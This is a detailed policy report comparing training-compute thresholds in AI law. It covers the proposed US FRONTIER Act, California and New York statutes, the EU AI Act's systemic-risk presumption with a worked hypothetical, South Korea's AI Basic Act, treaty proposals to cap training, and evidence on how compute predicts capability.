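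On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its main duties would have applied to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft probably used the 10^26 line, since the bill that grew out of it does. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites DLA Piper's view that these provisions appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

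The draft went further than California on enforcement. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed independent auditors to check their compliance every six months. The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, and penalties would have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years. The audits and transparency duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. That exchange drew most of the opposition. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state measures in court.

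### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026. It takes the part of the June draft that deals with frontier models and divides developers into three tiers. Compute alone determines who is in the bottom tier, while total revenue and spending on AI over the previous 36 months determine who is in the other two. Trahan's office says each tier also carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

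| Tier | Conditions | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from models in internal use |
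| Very large frontier developer | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess its safeguards continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test and SB 53's revenue test can classify the same company differently. Suppose two companies have each trained a model above 10^26 operations. One had revenue of $100 million last year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years, mostly investors' money. It would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. The other had revenue of $600 million last year, mostly from unrelated products, and has spent $200 million on AI. It is a large developer under SB 53 but would be in the bottom tier of the FRONTIER Act. The federal test better reflects the scale of a company's AI work, while California's requires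 only a figure that most companies already have in their accounts.

The auditor would check whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the standard the verification organisation would apply, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. SB 53 contains no such substantive test of safety. The test would be difficult to carry out because general-purpose AI has little history from which to calculate these probabilities, as Heim and Koessler observed of risk estimates in general. The bill leaves much of the method to the verification organisations. To apply for a licence, they would have to send the Commerce Department a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use.

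The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model by emergency order, after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day. This power would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, so 10^26 operations is the only numerical condition. The Secretary could not use it against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if tests showed that model to be extremely dangerous.

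The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them where they best separate developers whose work presents catastrophic risk from those whose work does not. The review would have to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency, which conflicts with the ban on lowering the thresholds. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, the right response may be to lower the compute threshold, which only Congress could do. Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce could have raised or lowered it.

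### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9(b) of the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI, and their protections for minors. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing duties would survive.

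On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won control of the House, Trahan released a revised summary that replaces this clause with "floor preemption". State laws more protective than the bill would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which notes that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

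A federal floor is simple to apply to a single measure such as a reporting deadline. The bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than California's 15 days, so the federal deadline would prevail. A floor is harder to apply to the definitions, because California's revenue test is stricter for a company with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending, while the federal test is stricter for a laboratory funded by investors. Congress or the courts would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one developer at a time.

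The bill was still in committee at the start of December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Instrument | Compute line | Second condition | Main duties or effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Report training, security and test results | Rescinded January 2025 |
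| Order 14110, biology | 10^23 | Mainly biological sequence data | Same reports | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Commerce reporting rule | 10^26 | None | Quarterly reports | Proposed September 2024, never final |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Closed weights, and at least as powerful as the best open-weight model | Licence to export weights | Abandoned May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | Vetoed September 2024 |
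| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, registration | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heaviest duties | Safety and child protection plans, incident reports | Died in state Senate, 2026 |
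| Great American AI Act draft | Probably 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, audits every six months | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for upper tiers | Reports, audits, verification, emergency orders | In committee, under revision |
| Order 14409 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Voluntary oversight | Signed June 2026 |

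## The European Union's 10^25 presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act singles out the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. The developer can try to disprove this. The Act calls the developer the "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company has its headquarters. California sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and treats any general-purpose model above it as a frontier model by definition, regardless of its capabilities.

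### From operations to systemic risk

Article 51(1) of the AI Act creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A systemic risk is one specific to such capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market, because many people use the model or because the model could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. This definition is much broader than California's "catastrophic risk", which covers only mass casualties or very costly damage from a single incident.

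Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk, and its developer takes on the extra duties for that class.

The European Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a moving standard that rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations probably used about a tenth as much compute as the largest runs of 2025, or less. It may be well behind the models those runs produced, but the law still presumes that it matches their capabilities.

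Conversely, a developer with unusually good methods might match the leading models with less than 10^25 operations. Its model would meet the definition in Article 51(1) and so belong to the systemic-risk class. But on the Commission's reading, compute is the only measure that currently triggers notification, so the developer would not have to tell anyone, and the Commission would have to find out about the model itself. (A separate compute test covers companies that modify someone else's model.)

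### How the number entered the Act

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on the Act in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Government representatives twice revised the mandate of the Council's negotiators in the ten days before the last round of negotiations, according to a Council document. That round ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and settled all the remaining political issues.

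It is uncertain who proposed 10^25 or what calculation it was based on. President Biden had signed Order 14110, with its threshold of 10^26, about five weeks before the final talks, so a figure ten times higher was already public. Bauerle Danzman and colleagues had suggested 10^25 in September for American investment rules, but neither precedent explains why the Europeans chose it.

The Act uses compute because, according to the explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities only after it is on the market, and cumulative compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act entered into force in August 2024. The same text calls the threshold "initial", and the Commission is expected to adjust it and add benchmarks.

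### The lower line at 10^23

The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a developer must first determine whether its model is one. The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, which is hard to check. The European Commission therefore added a second compute threshold, 10^23 operations, in its guidelines of July 2025. A model whose training exceeded that threshold is probably general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video.

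The Commission chose 10^23 operations as the amount of compute that developers typically use to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the short formula, a model of that size needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more text than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With one trillion tokens, it would reach only 6 × 10^21.

The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission said it raised the figure because the smallest models among its original examples came from universities and non-profit research groups, and it did not think these were representative of what the Act should cover.

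The lower threshold of 10^23 operations is only indicative, and most of the Commission's examples concern models that exceed it without being general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it produces text. The same goes for models that only compose music or sharpen images. A chess or weather model of that size doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't generate language or images. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 can count as general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

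The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidelines matter a good deal in practice, because only the Commission can enforce these rules and it has announced that it will follow the interpretation they set out.

### What changes above 10^25

Article 53, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, mainly requires documentation and does not require developers to find out whether their models are dangerous. The developer of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

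Article 55 places four further duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and misuse. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main pre-training run, so testing once before release would not be enough.

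| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
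| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | No | No | Yes |
| Protection of the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The first two columns describe models outside the systemic-risk class. To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. An open-weight model released on more restrictive terms gets no exemption, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

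Open-source developers lose their exemptions for models above the threshold. Some of the documentation they must then provide requires little new disclosure. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, which open-source developers have already published. It also includes where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, which open-source developers do not always reveal.

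The Article 55 duties are the more serious burden for open developers. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add a safeguard or withdraw the model after an incident. An open developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to do more to reduce risk before release. Protecting the parameters against theft makes sense during training and testing but has little point once they are public.

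Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with more specific measures. A developer that prefers its own methods has to convince the Commission that they are adequate.

### A hypothetical model goes through the procedure

Suppose that Larch, an imaginary Canadian company, plans a language model with 100 billion parameters for release in Europe. It will pre-train the model on 15 trillion tokens:

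6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is below the 10^25 threshold. But the legal total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning, for which Larch has budgeted another 3.0 × 10^24. Its forecast is therefore 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Deciding which other computation counts toward the total is complicated.

The Commission expects Larch to make this estimate before pre-training begins, because a company has to reserve its chips in advance and so can know roughly how much compute it will use. If Larch had forecast 8 × 10^24, it would not have needed to notify anyone, but it would have had to keep tracking its compute use throughout the model's life in case the total rose.

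According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, Larch must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the requirement or of learning that it will. If Larch settles its plan on 1 March, the notification is due by mid-March, before training starts. The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant digits, "1.2 × 10^25 FLOP", and describe how Larch made it.

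Larch thinks its model will be ordinary and wants to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. Article 52(2) lets a developer argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, but the developer has to submit its arguments with the notification. Larch therefore has to make its case within two weeks, before the model exists.

The developer makes two arguments. First, it has trained a series of smaller models, measured their scores on standard tests and extended the trend to the planned size. The predicted scores are well below those of the leading models. Second, it will train the finished model to refuse questions about weapons.

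The second argument fails. In its guidelines, the European Commission rules out safeguards as a reason for leaving a model out of the class, because the risk remains and must still be managed. Larch may use the same safeguards later to help meet its Article 55 duties.

The first argument is of the right kind, because the Commission specifically mentions benchmark forecasts from scaling analyses as evidence. Larch should add anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The burden of proof is on Larch, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which helps Larch, whose model is only 20% above it. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a test result. The unpredictability of larger models, which Anderljung and colleagues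 gave as a reason for early rules, also counts against Larch.

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and waiting for it does not suspend Larch's duties. They begin when the model crosses 10^25 operations, which in this example happens a third of the way through fine-tuning, perhaps months after the notification.

If the Commission intends to reject Larch's arguments, it must first send Larch a draft of the decision, hear its response and let it see the file. The Commission must also give reasons for its final decision. After a rejection, the model remains classified as having systemic risk, and Larch's duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

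If the Commission accepts the arguments, Larch's extra duties end when it receives the decision. Larch must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if further training makes the model much better than forecast. The Commission can still put the model back in the class later on other grounds.

The outcome of a case like this is hard to predict without published decisions to compare it with. On the wording alone, Larch's chances improve as the leading models move further ahead of its own, since the Commission has to judge whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The Act treats a successful rebuttal as an exception, but more and more developers will have a reasonable argument because the threshold is fixed while the most advanced models keep improving. Whether to raise the threshold is actively debated.

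### Designation without the presumption

If Larch had instead stopped at 6 × 10^24 operations and its model had become very popular, the Commission could still have designated the model as one with systemic risk under Article 52(4), either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

The criteria in Annex XIII include the quality and size of the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and the number of businesses and individuals that use it. Several of these have little to do with training compute. The European Commission says a model below the threshold can be risky because of, for example, its reach or its "scaffolding", the software around it that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks.

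Unlike the presumption, designation requires the Commission to make an overall assessment of the model, and the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer of its decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission confirms the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 gives no similar right to a developer whose rebuttal failed, which makes the two weeks before notification even more important.

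The Commission can also designate a model if the developer should have notified the Commission about it but did not. The duties then apply from the date the model passed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the developer for failing to notify.

### Who can move the line

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law under a power the legislators have granted and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can raise or lower the thresholds, which gives it more freedom than regulators now have in California or would have under the American FRONTIER Act.

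The Commission can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks and indicators of capability, or to update the criteria in Annex XIII. A benchmark could cover highly capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, since a developer could then have to notify the Commission based on a test score.

The 10^25 threshold had not changed by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk. That text incorporates the first set of amendments to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The legislators' main concern was that businesses lacked the technical standards they needed to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act. They also added a ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. The consolidated text marks new and amended passages, and there are none in Articles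 51, 52 or 53. The Omnibus's effect on Article 55 and Annex XIII is less certain, so anyone relying on their exact wording should check the amended Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them with fines. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, offered to work closely with companies that had signed the Code of Practice and promised not to treat incomplete compliance as a breach of the Code if they were acting in good faith. Full enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

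The AI Office can now evaluate a general-purpose model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check compliance when the documents it has are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks in a model classified as posing them. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for enforcement. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers did. The Commission can demand access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and for more. It can also make the developer switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing,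 presumably to stop the company from learning the tests and preparing for them. When the Commission assesses whether an evaluator is independent, it considers that person's contracts with the developer over the previous 12 months.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. In urgent cases, it can act sooner and temporarily keep a model off the market if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

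The Commission can use that last power against any provider of a general-purpose model if there is an apparent infringement. The 10^25 threshold determines which developers must actively look for danger, but it does not limit this power. By contrast, the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would not require the American regulator to show a violation, but it would not cover models below 10^26 operations.

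Little is public about how the Commission has applied these rules to individual models. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and it has not publicly confirmed in its guidance that it has designated a model or accepted a rebuttal. Press reports are a poor substitute for the list. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral only as examples of companies that the rules for general-purpose models would affect, and reported no decision on any particular model.

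A model above the threshold enters the class automatically under the Act, and its developer may have notified the Commission privately, so the missing list does not mean that the class is empty. It is also unclear whether the Commission has used its new powers against anyone. It can request documents or hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" about a company's internal testing and safeguards before it opens formal proceedings, and outsiders may not hear of either.

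## Compute thresholds in other countries and in international proposals

South Korea appears to be the only country outside the European Union and the United States with a compute threshold in binding national law. It uses the American threshold of 10^26 operations but adds two conditions. Most other governments have preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. The proposals that rely most heavily on compute are draft international agreements, some of which would ban training runs above a given size.

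### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with an enforcement decree, a presidential regulation that supplies the details. Article 32 imposes safety duties on a business whose AI system reaches a "cumulative amount of computation for learning" set by presidential decree, as translated by Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. The government can therefore change the threshold without a new statute. Park traces the article partly to California's vetoed SB 1047.

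South Korea's government proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations in November 2025. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains the choice by citing advances in the technology and foreign rules, noting that the EU used 10^25 and California 10^26. It gives no calculation connecting either number to a level of danger. An English version of the announcement mistakenly gives the threshold in one place as operations "per second", and some later commentary repeats the error.

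Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that a system is covered only if it reaches 10^26, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a risk of broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The September 2025 drafts may have been broader. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes them as covering systems above 10^26 "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk".

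In the EU, a model above the threshold is in the systemic-risk class unless its developer successfully argues otherwise, whereas South Korea's Article 32 covers a system above the threshold only if it also meets the other two conditions. The condition about state-of-the-art technology makes the test partly relative, since a model trained with 10^26 operations could stop qualifying once newer methods have overtaken it. A system trained with less compute is not covered, however dangerous it is. The article applies to AI systems of every kind, so a specialised system could qualify even though California's definition of a frontier model would exclude it.

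### What Korean developers must do

The duties fall on the developer that trained the system. Another company can take them on by substantially modifying the system, for example by retraining a third or more of its parameters or fine-tuning it in a way that changes its risks. Neither example depends on how much compute the modification uses.

Article 32 requires the developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Under the ministry's much more detailed guidance, as Eichen describes it, developers should look for risks through red-team tests and studies of past incidents, and update their documented assessments every quarter. The people who assess the risks must be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After acting to reduce a risk, the developer must assess it again to see whether the measures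 worked.

A developer must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning about it, describe its initial response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days. California allows 15 days for the first report in most cases. The Korean definition of an incident is also broader because it can include illegal output or the exposure of personal information, if the effects are significant. The developer has three months to send the ministry its safety documentation after determining that a system meets the criteria, and one month to update the documentation if a modification increases the risk.

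The procedures are demanding, but the penalties are small. The ministry can order a company to correct or suspend whatever breaks the rules, and it can fine a company that ignores the order up to 30 million won. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, converts this to $20,300. That is about a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation, and about 0.03% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in a run of 10^26 operations. The power to suspend is therefore the more serious threat to a developer that can afford such a run.

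For at least the first year, the ministry is generally not investigating or fining anyone. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says the exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Park recounts that one legislator proposed a bill to postpone enforcement by three years, but it did not get through committee.

Korean officials' claim that their safety duties for frontier AI were a world first is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and California's law had been in force for three weeks when Korea's Act took effect. Jie reports that the Korean government believed at the time that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, so the duties may have applied to no one. Park agrees that no Korean model had reached 10^26, but cites estimates by the research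 group Epoch AI of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he considers speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, the government must have thought that those models failed one of the other two conditions.

Critics disagree about what is wrong with the threshold. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls it a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* treats the choice of 10^26, ten times the European figure, as part of a strategy to keep the law's reach as small as possible. Lowering the number would address IAPP's complaint but not ITIF's objection to the metric itself. Park, a member of the presidential council on AI strategy, wants the government to reconsider the threshold because the computing a model uses to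 answer questions now matters as much to its abilities as its training.

South Korea amended the decree in July 2026. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes on public procurement, support for start-ups and help for vulnerable groups, so the threshold is probably still 10^26.

### China's draft and its actual rules

Chinese scholars led by Zhang Linghan proposed a general AI law in March 2024. Their draft would impose additional safety duties on "critical AI", which includes AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with major effects on people's lives or liberty, and foundation models that reach an unspecified level of compute, parameters or use. A widely used model could therefore qualify even if its developer had trained it with little compute.

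The draft is not a government bill, and Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted. China's binding rules instead target particular applications, with separate measures for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes), generative AI services and the labelling of AI-generated content.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. These requirements can apply to a chatbot built on a small model but not to a much larger model that a company uses only internally. Chinese regulators are mainly concerned with how a service could affect public discussion, and training compute is a poor measure of that.

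### Countries that regulate uses instead

In its 2023 white paper, the British government proposed to "regulate based on the outcomes AI is likely to generate in particular applications" (quoted in Park) and rejected attaching rules to a whole technology. On that reasoning, the same model may need strict rules in a hospital and hardly any in a video game, even though its training compute is the same in both. The government moved somewhat towards compute in its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper. It suggested that training compute and benchmark results might together determine which highly capable general-purpose systems any future duties would cover, but it did not propose a numerical threshold.

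India's 2025 AI guidelines say the country's general approach is "not to regulate the underlying technology itself" but to have existing regulators govern its applications. They also say the current assessment of risks does not justify a separate AI law. This position rules out a compute threshold for now, although the guidelines do not discuss one. Singapore's national strategy likewise argues that each use of AI raises different risks and may need its own risk threshold.

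Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and adoption, and relies on guidance and cooperation instead of penalties. It imposes so few mandatory duties that it has little need for a threshold to determine who bears them. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act focused mainly on how people use AI and would have regulated "high-impact" systems, a term that Korean legislators borrowed. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025.

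The main international agreements contain no compute threshold either. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, governments should match their measures to the severity and probability of harm. The G7's voluntary code of conduct does not use compute to define the systems it covers.

### Treaty proposals that would cap training

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". This limit did not require signatories to agree on a number, but it was hard to apply because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute and no standard test could show whether an unfinished model would be more powerful. Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty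 that would ban developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers think AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would be exempt from these controls.

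This is a severe limit. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the permitted training compute, and even Qwen3-8B, small by current standards, took 1.7 times the limit. GPT-3, from 2020, would have been legal but subject to monitoring. The agreement would stop development but let people keep using existing models.

To verify compliance with the limits, governments would track AI chips and gather them in monitored facilities. The requirement would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, 16 of those chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations but nearly five years to reach 10^24. A developer with a cluster that small could secretly exceed the monitoring threshold, but would have to combine its chips with others to reach the cap in any useful time.

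Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would undermine a fixed cap. The ban would be hard to enforce, since a few researchers can work on an algorithm without the large buildings and power supplies that reveal a big cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement.

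Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher cap in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would ban training runs above 10^27 operations and limit finished models to running at 10^20 operations per second. The second limit restricts how much computation a model can do once it is in use, which training compute does not measure.

### How a cap differs from a trigger

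A trigger allows a developer to cross the compute threshold if it accepts the duties that follow, while a cap prohibits crossing it. All the laws now in force use compute as a trigger. The emergency power in the proposed FRONTIER Act would also work as a trigger, because it requires an official finding of danger as well as 10^26 operations.

Mistakes do more harm under a cap, because developers may not train models above it, so nobody learns whether those models would have been harmless. A cap also needs wider participation. California can get useful safety reports from its own developers even if other places don't require them, but a cap meant to prevent superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it.

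The two kinds of threshold may also have to move in opposite directions. A trigger meant to select the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute, or it will cover a growing number of ordinary models. A cap meant to keep AI below a certain capability level has to fall as algorithms improve. If new methods halve the compute needed to reach that level, the cap must fall by half to have the same effect.

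| Rule or proposal | Threshold in operations | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, smaller frontier developers | 10^26 | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Risk management |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two other conditions | Risk management |
| MIRI draft, lower threshold | 10^22 | Disclosure and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, upper threshold | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^27 | Prohibition |

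MIRI would prohibit training runs a hundred times smaller than those for which California requires disclosure. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's proposed cap well below existing models to leave a margin of safety, because they fear that further progress could be catastrophic and hard to predict. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher and would have allowed runs larger than any in 2025.

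## How well training compute predicts capability

The first premise of the case for compute thresholds is that more compute generally makes a model more capable. This premise combines three claims: more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error raises scores on standard tests, and higher scores reflect an ability to do useful work. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

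### From compute to prediction error

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction error, or "loss", fell in a regular way as training compute grew. They advised developers to put more of any extra compute into parameters than into data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice in 2022, finding that the two should grow equally. Their scaling law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Each doubling of N shrinks the second term by the same proportion, and each doubling of D does the same to the third. Equal improvements therefore take more and more compute, which is why researchers compare models by multiples of compute.

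The scaling law holds for a given training method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models.

The same team collected prediction errors for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute varied by a factor of more than 100 million. They tried about 90 versions of the scaling law, most with a term for a model's publication date. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in error among models left out of the fitting. It used parameters, data and date together, so the 91% overstates what compute alone can predict. They also found that growth in compute reduced error more than better algorithms did.

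### From prediction error to test scores

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, rise less smoothly with compute. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero or chance while the questions are too hard, then climbing, then levelling off. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found this pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did no better than guessing, and above that point accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, but individual models' scores were much further from the trend.

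Training compute gives a usable forecast of a model's average performance across many tasks, but it is not a reliable guide to performance on any one of them. Erben and colleagues draw this conclusion partly from a 2024 study by David Owen, a researcher at Epoch AI. This matters for regulation because the abilities that worry legislators, such as finding security flaws, are specific ones.

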